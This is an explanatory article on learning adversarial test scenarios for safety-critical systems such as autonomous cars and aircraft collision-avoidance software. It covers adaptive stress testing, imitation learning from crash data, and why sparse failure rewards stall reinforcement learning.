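# Learning adversarial test scenarios for safety-critical systems without demonstrations or clear rewards

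## What is automated failure discovery, and what are the tester's two missing ingredients?

Automated failure discovery uses one program to find the conditions under which another system, such as a self-driving car, aircraft collision-avoidance software or a walking robot, behaves dangerously. Engineers run the system in a simulator while the testing program varies the conditions, for example by moving other road users or adding errors to sensor readings, until the system breaks a stated safety rule or the computing budget runs out. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the methods, which come from optimisation, robot path planning, machine learning and the statistics of rare events.

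### Why random testing is slow

A prototype that crashes every hour needs no special program to expose it. The trouble starts with mature systems, which fail so seldom that ordinary testing may never show a failure. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who wants confidence $C$ that the failure rate lies below $p$ therefore needs

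$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs without a single failure, which for 95% confidence comes to about $3/p$. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put the bare minimum at $1/p$ runs. Stopping there is generous to the system: one whose true failure rate is exactly $p$ would pass such a test more than a third of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to American roads, where human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, instead of only putting an upper limit on it, would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and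 about 400 years.

The ride-hailing company Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes per million miles causing serious injury or death, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. That is enough mileage for a clear comparison of harms that occur at that frequency. The RAND threshold for deaths is harder to meet because it assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate, which can change when a developer revises the software. Waymo also drove these miles after releasing the cars. It describes the figures as retrospective and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready.

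Road testing before release endangers the public, which is one reason O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built the simulator described in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. It ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors could cover RAND's 275 million miles in about fifteen days. If the simulated car killed people at the same rate as human drivers, those miles would produce about three fatal crashes, for one version of the software. Simulation makes random testing safe and much cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to find each failure.

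### The parts of the problem

In Corso and colleagues' formulation, a system under test $\mathcal{M}$ operates in an environment $\mathcal{E}$. A safety property $\psi$ states that some bad event will not happen, for example that two aircraft will never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A failure is any violation of that property. The tester, which many papers call the adversary, chooses disturbances, which are anything about the surroundings that it controls. Since the system and the environment stay fixed, a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ determines the sequence of states, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. A scenario is a starting situation together with its disturbances, and a rollout is one complete simulated run.

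The function $f$ is usually a black box. Engineers can feed in disturbances and observe the output, but they either do not know the system's inner workings or find them too complex to reason about. White-box analysis uses those inner workings and, in the case of formal verification, can prove that no failure exists. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Black-box testing scales to larger systems and can find failures, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Stanford AI Lab cites tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the researchers had no access to the simulator's state and could only set the seed of its random number generator. Under these conditions, an organisation can let outsiders test a system without revealing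 how it works.

### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example that researchers have used repeatedly to compare testers. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction, while a pedestrian is crossing. At every time step the tester sets six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, each along and across the road. The tester can therefore cause a collision through odd walking, bad sensing, or both.

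In a later version, from *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020), a run lasts at most 50 steps of a tenth of a second. Even this toy scenario takes up to 300 numbers to describe, and halving the time step doubles the count. Average disturbances lead to a collision when the pedestrian starts four metres from the centre of the car's lane, but only unlikely ones do when the pedestrian starts six metres away.

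Koren and colleagues define how unlikely a disturbance is with a bell curve centred on zero, so that on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors read correctly, and larger deviations are less probable. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour might depend on where the car is or on who is paying attention. The car is controlled by a simple modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. It treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle and ignores anyone still on the kerb, so it can fail to react in time when someone steps out quickly. Koren and colleagues say that this is not a safe driver, so a collision at the crosswalk is evidence about the tester but provides little information about commercial cars.

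### Three tasks

With these parts in place, Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

At the crosswalk, any disturbances that end in a collision will do, including a pedestrian who accelerates like a racing car. Engineers use falsification to uncover kinds of failure they had not thought of. Most-likely-failure analysis brings in the probability $p(\mathbf{x})$ of the disturbances and looks for the most probable sequence that still ends badly:

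$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

The racing pedestrian now loses to one who speeds up slightly while the sensors misread her position by a little. Failure probability estimation, which matters most for certification, concerns how often the system fails when disturbances arise at their natural frequency:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

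where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one for a failure and zero otherwise. Falsification can do without $p(\mathbf{x})$. The other two answers are only as good as that model of the world, which engineers build from expert judgement or from recorded data.

Estimating $P_{\text{fail}}$ by plain random sampling runs straight back into the $1/p$ problem, and the usual remedy is importance sampling. The idea is to draw dangerous cases more often than they occur, from some other distribution $q$, and then to weight each one by how likely it really was:

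$$w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}, \qquad \hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed runs } i} w_i,$$

where $n$ counts all the runs, including the safe ones.

If the simulator makes a certain sudden dash into the road a thousand times as common as it is on the street, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of a collision. The estimate is right on average so long as $q$ leaves some chance of drawing every possible failure. How quickly it settles depends on $q$, which is hard to choose well. The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in their true proportions, but O'Kelly and colleagues point out that writing it down requires the probability the engineer is trying to estimate.

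### Two ways to train a tester

A tester that learns to act step by step is commonly modeled as an agent in a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The Markov assumption is that the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Here the agent is the tester, its actions are the disturbances, and the car is part of the environment. If the simulator's state is hidden, the list of disturbances so far can stand in for it, because the tester controls everything random in the simulation and replaying the list always leads to the same point.

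A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action from a state, and it is usually a neural network. Its value is the total reward it collects from a given state onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ setting the weight of later rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps after the agent sets out from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways the run could unfold.

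A policy can respond to what the car does, while a scenario is one fixed list of numbers. At the crosswalk, a policy can move the pedestrian forward if the car brakes late and hold her back if it brakes early.

Imitation learning builds a policy from recordings of an expert doing the task, called demonstrations. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this is appealing because, in many real settings, people find it hard to specify a reward. The simplest version trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Adversarial imitation learning adds a second network, trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy improves by becoming harder to distinguish. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks during training, not to causing a crash. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation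 of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) likewise distinguishes this kind of imitation, which produces realistic road users, from failure search, which looks for conditions that defeat the system under test. Imitation is still useful in testing, since recordings of ordinary motorists are plentiful. O'Kelly and colleagues used it to learn how these motorists behave from videos of highway traffic, which gave them their version of $p(\mathbf{x})$.

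Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more probable. It can therefore discover behaviour that no expert showed. But if every run in a batch earns the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for favouring some actions over others.

### No expert and no early reward

Failure discovery tends to lack both demonstrations to imitate and a clear reward. A tester that learned by imitation would need demonstrations of how to make this particular system fail, and nobody is an expert at that. Driving logs are of little help. *RCG* (2025), which grounds generated scenarios in real crashes, starts from the observation that large driving datasets overwhelmingly record normal behaviour, and that truly critical interactions remain sparse or missing even after efforts to mine the data for danger.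 *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same scarcity. Crash records do exist, and *KG-ASG* (2026) uses structured knowledge of collisions to guide its generator. However, these records mostly show how human drivers crash, and may not include a fault specific to one car's software.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, but the tester's reward is sparse, meaning it stays uninformative until a rare event occurs. If the tester is rewarded only for causing a collision at the crosswalk, a near miss gets the same reward as an uneventful crossing, so the tester must succeed before it has anything to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and after 300,000 training episodes it fell about once in every 110,000 runs. A tester starting from random trials would wait a very long time for its first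 reward. Engineers can add a reward at every step for choosing likely disturbances, but Koren and Kochenderfer warn that this may steer the tester away from failures, since a mature system fails only when unlikely things happen.

Both shortages come from the rarity of dangerous events, the problem described in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022). The paper is mainly about training and validating the car, where imitation learning has too few dangerous examples and reinforcement learning suffers from sparse rewards and noisy updates, but the argument also applies to the tester. It also explains why the standard methods struggle when events are rare and variables are many. Importance sampling can handle rare events, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which has mostly confined it to short scenes with few road users. Deep learning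 can handle many variables but needs informative examples more often than rare events provide them. A five-second crosswalk scene with 300 free numbers already presents both difficulties to some degree.

All this assumes that a failure is easy to recognise once it occurs. That is a fair assumption for a collision or a fallen robot, because a few lines of code can check for it and anyone who doubts the result can replay the run. Other failures are hard to define. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up from behind, and ask whether it behaved correctly. The answer depends on how much the manoeuvre endangered other people and on which exceptions the rule allows, and reasonable people will disagree about the exceptions. Instead of judging correctness, O'Kelly and colleagues measured the smallest time to collision during a run and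 counted anything below a threshold as dangerous. That is workable, but choosing the measure and threshold still requires judgement. Ding and colleagues caution that a poor risk measure yields scenarios that are either trivial for the car or too rare to happen in the real world.

A faster search helps find rare collisions, but when it is disputed whether a collision counts as a failure, engineers have to rewrite the safety property. For example, a rule that forbids all contact would count it as a failure when a pedestrian runs into the side of a stopped car, though few engineers would want to fix the car because of that. Each time engineers rewrite the property, they change which runs the tester should have been looking for.

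## Why can a tester not simply imitate examples of failure?

Suppose an engineer did have a folder of recorded collisions at the crosswalk, each listing what the pedestrian and the sensors did at every time step. The simplest way to use it is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded moment as a separate training example. Given $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, the engineer adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network to minimise

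$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the network's action lies from the expert's. For continuous actions such as an acceleration, it is usually the squared difference. The formula contains no reward and needs no simulator, which makes the method cheap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a paper on language-model agents, point out the price: a learner trained this way never observes the outcomes of its own actions.

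### How small errors compound

The problem with imitation appears when the learner starts to act. Suppose a pedestrian policy trained to copy recorded failures walks slightly too fast in the first second, and the car brakes earlier than it did in the recordings. The policy must now respond to a car that is already braking, but in every demonstration the car braked too late. Its next action is therefore less reliable, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Researchers call the mismatch between the training situations and the ones the policy encounters covariate shift, and they call the resulting buildup of mistakes compounding error.

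A policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of the crosswalk's 50 steps makes half a mistake per run on average if it recovers from every mistake. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average rises to about 11 wrong steps, and doubling the length of the run raises it to 37.

Imitation error can be worse when actions are continuous, as they are for a tester that sets accelerations and sensor errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the controlled system is stable. The review of earlier theory in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that the problem is milder with discrete states and actions. Exponential growth is possible but not certain, and the error may well be smaller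 in a five-second crossing.

The known remedies depend on the expert, who must either provide demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations or provide more of them as training proceeds. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger, the standard version of the second remedy. The learned policy runs, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy is trained again with those answers added to the training data. A driving instructor can do this for a car that has drifted out of its lane, but an expert training a tester would have to look at a half-finished crossing, with the car already braking, and name the acceleration that would still cause a collision.

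A policy can also commit to several actions at a time, which leaves fewer decision points where errors can build up. In the extreme case, the tester plays back a whole recorded list of disturbances and no longer responds to the car. If the software is unchanged and the simulator is repeatable, the playback only reproduces a failure the engineer already knows about.

### A discriminator in place of a reward

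Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, is a form of the two-network method introduced earlier, and it does not need an expert on call. The learner acts in the simulator, and its policy $\pi$ and the second network, the discriminator $D$, pursue opposite ends of one objective:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

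Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $D$ gives a number near one to situation-action pairs that look like the learner's and near zero to those that look like the expert's. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, favours policies that keep some randomness.

The discriminator's output then determines the reward. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui et al., 2024) uses $r = -\log D(s,a)$, where $D$ is close to 1 for actions that are almost certainly the learner's. An action scored at 0.99 therefore gets a reward of 0.01, while one scored at 0.1 gets 2.3. When $D$ cannot distinguish the learner's actions from the examples, it outputs 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The reward is positive at every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the learner to maximize it.

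Errors compound less because the learner also receives feedback in the situations its own mistakes lead to. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* reports that the first use of GAIL on highway data produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than behaviour cloning, particularly over longer runs. It also notes that training is unstable, especially with several learners on the road at once.

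GAIL's discriminator rewards behavior that resembles the demonstrations, so the method depends on having the right ones. With a good stock of crash demonstrations, GAIL could in theory address both of the tester's shortages, because the discriminator would reward a promising approach long before the collision.

### Why the right demonstrations are missing

Ordinary driving logs contain very few crashes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that the shortage gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it meets fewer dangerous situations to learn from. Footage from other sources also yields few usable examples. Lu, Wang and colleagues began with roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. After discarding clips with poor visibility, unavoidable collisions or too little lead-up, they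 kept about 144 scenarios containing 385 usable trajectories.

Accident data keeps accumulating, but as noted earlier, most of it involves human drivers rather than autonomous vehicles. Lu and colleagues report that autonomous vehicle logs contain few real accidents. Hao and colleagues cite 522 crashes from reports that the US road-safety regulator published in 2022, but that figure covers every manufacturer and includes cars that only have driver assistance.

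Even a real failure by the car being tested can go out of date. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) compares three driving policies in the same merging scene, with the other car's behaviour kept fixed. One merged too early and crashed. Another hesitated, and the car behind ran into it. The third waited for a gap and merged safely. All three used the same basic driving skills but had trained on different scenarios.

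That is a single, hand-picked example, but *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among five planners, the parts of self-driving systems that choose their paths. A planner trained by imitation tended to respond late or not at all when the car ahead braked. A rule-based planner responded, but swerved so abruptly that it became unstable. Some failures carry over from one system to another, but a tester cannot assume that they will.

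Specialists would struggle to write the demonstrations by hand. RCG observes that building scenarios manually from accident patterns takes a great deal of effort and expertise and still covers only a few types. Specialists know how people crash, but a neural network's weak point may be a particular sensor error at a particular moment that looks harmless to a person. If anyone knew about that weak point, the developer would presumably have fixed it.

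### What ordinary driving can teach

A tester can still learn a good deal from recordings that contain no crashes. A tester rewarded only for collisions soon finds absurd ones, such as cars reversing into each other or swerving across a motorway at full lock. Recordings of normal traffic are abundant, and a model trained on them, known as a human-driving prior, can restrict the tester to behaviour that a person might show.

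Hao and colleagues built such a tester in two stages. They first trained a GAIL policy on recorded traffic, using a stretch of American highway (the NGSIM dataset) and a busy junction (INTERACTION). They then trained a second policy by reinforcement learning to drive one car so as to endanger another, with the reward

$$R_t = R_{\text{danger},t} + 0.02\, R_{\text{natural},t}.$$

The danger term grows as the attacking car closes the initial gap. It adds one point for hitting the car under test and subtracts one for hitting anyone else. The naturalness term compares the range of actions the attacker might take with the range the GAIL policy might take in the same situation, and is highest when the two match. GAIL therefore determined what counted as normal, while a formula the researchers wrote by hand directed the attack.

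Their main result is a 44% efficiency gain over a tester trained on the danger term alone. Efficiency here is a weighted sum of the naturalness and danger scores, not the number of crashes found per hour of computing. On the highway data, naturalness rose from 0.25 to 0.81 and danger fell from 0.64 to 0.46. At the junction, the efficiency gain was only 1%.

The paper does not state the weights, and no pair of weights adding up to one reproduces both of its highway totals. With equal weights, the published scores give a gain of 43% on the highway and a loss of 12% at the junction. The comparison also favours the new tester because it was rewarded in training for its naturalness score and its rival was not.

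Over 2,000 simulated runs, adding the prior reduced the share in which the attacker hit the car under test from 62.84% to 42.17%. But the attacker's accelerations and steering moved much closer to those of normal traffic, and the rear-to-rear and other bizarre collisions that the danger-only tester produced disappeared. This is good evidence that a prior makes attacks more plausible. It is weaker evidence about finding faults in a real product, since the car under test was a stand-in that followed simple rules for keeping its distance and changing lanes.

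### SEAL's skills and learned score

SEAL divides the work differently. It starts from a recorded scene and picks one car to turn against the car under test. A motion predictor trained on ordinary driving looks at the first second and proposes 32 ways in which that car might continue over the next eight. A separate network then scores each proposal on two quantities. The first is closeness to a collision,

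$$f_{\text{coll}} = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{8}\min_t d_t\Big),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the two cars at time $t$. A closest approach of two metres scores 0.78 and one of sixteen metres scores 0.14. The second quantity is how far the manoeuvre would push the car under test off its previous path, so that forcing it to swerve or brake hard also counts.

Stoler and colleagues trained the scoring network on simulated encounters with a rule-based driver. When the network ranks a new proposal, it also uses data on how the current car drove in up to five earlier runs of the same scene. This gives SEAL some information about the particular system it is testing, which pure imitation lacks.

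The attacking car follows the winning proposal until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger. It then switches to a policy that can react, built from driving skills that each last ten time steps. Stoler and colleagues cut these skills out of demonstrations and sorted them into benign and adversarial groups. The adversarial skills came from the moments before a collision or near miss. For each group, they trained a network, called a skill prior, that suggests skills suited to the current situation. During an attack, the policy uses the adversarial prior.

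SEAL could imitate examples of failure because it in effect made its own. The demonstrations came from simulated cars following a simple rule-based driving model, which crash often enough to fill a training set. They teach how to cut someone off or brake dangerously in general.

Stoler and colleagues compared SEAL with CAT, which chooses from the same kind of candidate list using a hand-written collision measure. The driving policies under test completed 60.0% of the unmodified scenes, 31.9% of SEAL's and 29.6% of CAT's. SEAL caused slightly fewer failures than CAT, but its attackers' movements were 35.3% closer to recorded driving on the paper's realism measure. Policies trained against SEAL also had success rates 21.5% higher, on average, than those trained with the best alternative in each setting. However, none of the policies drove reliably, and the best learned policy completed only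 59% of unmodified scenes. Good results against such policies don't show that a tester can find a fault that occurs once in a hundred thousand runs.

### Crash records as guides

Since 2025, several groups have gone back to crash records, but they seldom copy them outright. *KG-ASG* describes a move from replaying individual crashes to building families of scenarios from what happened before impact.

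RCG uses its 385 trajectories to refine a model, trained mainly on ordinary driving, that places similar behaviours close together. It then replaces the scoring rules in CAT and SEAL with a measure of how closely a proposed manoeuvre resembles known unsafe behaviour. Cars trained against the new scenarios had success rates 9.2% higher on average, a gain of three or four percentage points.

However, the scenarios became milder attacks. The cars under test survived 39.1% of them, compared with 33.2% for SEAL alone. The researchers also applied resemblance only after narrowing 32 candidates to the six that came closest to the car's earlier paths, so resemblance was not the only criterion.

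Peng and colleagues judged crash data too sparse and inconsistent to train a generator on. Their system, CrashSim, uses a traffic generator trained on ordinary driving and keeps a small library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes. It finds the library entry that best matches the current scene and uses that entry's motion and timing to steer the generator. Emergency braking takes up 32% of the sequence leading to impact in real crashes, compared with 22% in CrashSim and 12% in CrashSim without the library, so the records help, but the imitation is still incomplete.

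The resulting set of more than 4,000 scenarios separated the five planners far better than everyday scenes did, raising the spread in their normalised scores from 0.08 to 0.58. But Peng and colleagues generated each scenario around the path that a human driver had originally taken, and put the planners in afterwards. The scenarios therefore give every planner the same test and were not designed to target any one planner's weaknesses.

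Other groups create the crashes they learn from. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) presents a dataset made by turning ordinary driving logs into five types of collision, because real collisions are rare and unsafe to collect. Lu and colleagues designed their method for human crash data but tested it on synthetic collisions, with 7,000 risky states for each of three collision types on each kind of road. They created some of these by combining vehicles that had passed the same spot at different times. On a one-way road, their method raised the collision rate from 1.7–4.5% of runs to 7.9–20%, depending on the type of crash they wanted. This shows that the method can steer traffic towards a chosen kind of collision, but whether it would work equally well with real crash records remains untested.

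Better records would not remove the underlying difficulty, because the cloning loss does not include the system under test. Suppose an engineer clones behaviour from a fixed set of recordings and the developer then rewrites the car's software. Repeating the training gives the same policy, although the scenarios that make the car fail may have changed completely. Imitation can estimate $p(\mathbf{x})$, how people tend to behave, but whether $f(\mathbf{x})$ violates the safety property depends on the system under test. GAIL lets the learner interact with the new car in simulation, but still rewards it only for resembling the recordings.

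In each method, a component other than the prior had to push the tester towards a crash. Hao and colleagues used a distance formula, SEAL used predicted closeness, RCG filtered for nearby paths, and CrashSim's generator included a collision term. This push competes with the prior. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, realism reduced the tester's collisions by a third, and it is unclear from their results how many of the lost collisions were absurd and how many were faults worth fixing.

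## Why does reinforcement learning stall when the reward comes only at failure?

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can push the tester towards a crash, because an engineer can reward failure directly. Most researchers start from adaptive stress testing (AST), which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* after using it on aircraft software. At every step the tester picks a disturbance and receives a reward. The reward is designed so that the highest-scoring run is the most probable run that ends in failure.

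### From a probability to a reward

AST needs a model of the world that gives each disturbance $a_t$ a probability $P(a_t \mid s_t)$, which depends only on the current state. (For a continuous quantity such as an acceleration, $P$ is a probability density.) The disturbances are the only source of chance in the simulator, so the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The task of finding the most likely failure then becomes

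$$\max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{\text{end}} \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state in which the run stops.

Reinforcement learning algorithms add rewards up, whereas this formula multiplies probabilities. Taking logarithms closes the gap:

$$\log \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid s_t).$$

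The logarithm is increasing, so the run with the largest product also has the largest sum. This works only if the discount factor is one. At 0.99, a disturbance a hundred steps into the run would count only 37% as much as the first.

That leaves the condition that the run must end in failure. AST turns it into a penalty that makes every safe run worse than every failure. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, give the complete reward, which in slightly simplified notation is

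$$R_t = \begin{cases} \log P(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ 0 & \text{once it reaches a failure} \\ -\infty & \text{if the time limit passes without one.} \end{cases}$$

In practice engineers replace the infinite penalty with a large number, such as 10,000.

Suppose a run contains three disturbances with probabilities 0.9, 0.01 and 0.5 and ends in a collision. Its probability is 0.0045, and its total reward, the sum of the logarithms of the three probabilities, is −5.4. Another run contains three disturbances of probability 0.9 and ends safely. It is 162 times as probable, and its logarithms add up to only −0.3, but the penalty for ending without a collision lowers its total to −10,000.3. A more probable collision, with 0.1 in place of 0.01, would score −3.1, the highest of the three. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe the same ordering in *The Adaptive Stress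 Testing Formulation*, where any failure ranks above any safe run and more probable failures rank above less probable ones.

Koren and Kochenderfer print the formula with a minus sign in front of the logarithm. Read literally, this would reward the tester for choosing the least likely disturbances, but their explanation and the reward in their experiments both favor more likely ones.

### Why the reward misleads a tester that has found nothing

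The ordering works well once the tester has a failure to compare with other runs, but until then it has only safe runs. Suppose one safe run used three ordinary disturbances and scored −10,000.3. Another used disturbances as strange as those in the collision above and missed the pedestrian by a few centimetres, yet it received a lower reward of −10,005.4.

Learning stalls for two reasons. The failure term is the same for every safe run, so it doesn't show which one came closest to failure. The likelihood term varies between runs, but it steers the tester towards ordinary disturbances, as Koren and Kochenderfer warned.

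A policy-gradient algorithm, the usual kind for training a neural-network tester, shows how much damage this does. It runs a batch of $n$ simulations and changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (G_i - b) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward of run $i$ and $b$ is a baseline, for instance the batch's average reward. Runs that did better than the baseline make their own actions more probable, and runs that did worse make theirs less so.

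Take a system that fails once in 10,000 runs and a tester that trains on batches of 500. The expected number of failures per batch is $500/10{,}000 = 0.05$, and the chance that a batch contains none is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 0.95.$$

This is not an extreme case. Lee and colleagues cite nearly six million simulated aircraft encounters, in which a new collision-avoidance system let the aircraft come dangerously close in about one of every 5,700 encounters.

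In 19 batches out of 20, every run gets the same penalty, which cancels against the baseline. Only the likelihood term remains in $G_i - b$, so the update makes the tester draw ordinary disturbances more often. If the tester initially drew disturbances at their natural frequency, it now draws rare ones less often than they occur naturally. For example, if a collision requires a single disturbance more than 3.72 standard deviations from the average in one direction, a normal distribution produces one about once in 10,000 draws. If training narrows the tester's spread by a tenth, the rate drops to about 1 in 56,000, and fewer than one batch in a hundred contains a failure.

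Engineers can slow the narrowing with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. This preserves the chance of finding a failure at random but doesn't direct the search toward one. A tester that starts with a wider spread than occurs naturally may also find a failure before the spread narrows, which is more likely in an easy scenario than in a hard one.

If the twentieth batch of 500 runs contains one failure, and the algorithm rescales rewards to a standard spread, as many do, that run carries as much weight in the update as the other 499 combined. The update makes every action in the run more probable, including those that had nothing to do with the collision.

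The same problem occurs outside safety testing when successes are rare. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter language model to repair real software bugs. The model succeeded so rarely that nearly every group of attempts earned only zero rewards and produced a zero gradient. Stabilizing training stopped the model from getting worse but did not create any successes to reinforce. The problem is arguably worse for an AST tester, because its gradient in a batch with no failures is nonzero and points the wrong way.

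### The curse of rarity

In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and Feng give the general argument about noise. Let $Y$ be what one run contributes to one component of the gradient, and let $\mu$ be the average of $Y$, which the algorithm is trying to estimate. Let $B$ be the set of critical runs, which make up a small share $\rho$ of all runs. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of all other runs average to zero.

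An engineer could then estimate $\mu$ by averaging $Y$ over all $n$ runs, or by setting $Y$ to zero for every non-critical run before averaging. Both estimates are right on average. Their variances are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2}{n}, \qquad \sigma^2_{B} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] - \mu^2}{n},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_B$ equals one for a critical run and zero otherwise. Liu and Feng also assume that critical runs are no larger in their contributions than the rest, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. It follows that

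$$\sigma^2_{B} = \frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2}{n} \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma^2_{\text{all}}.$$

The estimate from all runs therefore has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance. Liu and Feng define the rarity $r$ as $-\log_{10}\rho$, so the factor is $10^r$. For events that occur once in 10,000 runs, $r$ is 4 and the variance is at least 10,000 times larger, so the algorithm would need at least 10,000 times as many runs to get the same precision.

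How far this applies to a particular tester depends on how well the two assumptions hold. Liu and Feng argue that the assumption about size is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. Their account fits a tester that gives every safe run a flat penalty of 10,000. Without a baseline, each safe run produces a large update against its own actions, and these updates cancel only over a great many runs. Subtracting a baseline removes most of that noise. If safe runs then contribute exactly zero, the two estimates are identical and the factor of 10,000 disappears.

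Critical runs are still scarce, so even the cleaner estimate has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{(1/\rho - 1)/n}$ times the gradient, where $\rho$ is the rate of critical runs and $n$ is the number of runs. With 500 runs and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the error is at least about 4.5 times the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient would take at least about a million runs for a single update.

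AST also breaks the assumption that non-critical runs cancel out, because its likelihood term makes them all push learning towards ordinary disturbances. The theorem explains why learning from the failure term is slow and noisy, but it does not cover this steady push in the wrong direction.

Counting more runs as critical makes critical runs less scarce. Liu and Feng warn against including only crashes, since near misses also carry information about what separates a crash from an escape. But the tester can use a near miss only if its reward differs from an uneventful run's, and under the AST reward above, the two rewards differ only in the likelihood term.

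### Near misses between aircraft

AST has nevertheless found failures in safety-critical software. Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close and has since become the international standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so AST could only choose random seeds, as in the black-box testing described earlier. It searched over these seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and returns most often to the promising branches.

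When pilots had no instruction to follow, the seeds determined how they flew through a statistical model built from radar recordings of American airspace. Sensors had no noise, and pilots followed every instruction perfectly after five seconds, or after three seconds if it changed an earlier instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning a breach of the separation limits given earlier.

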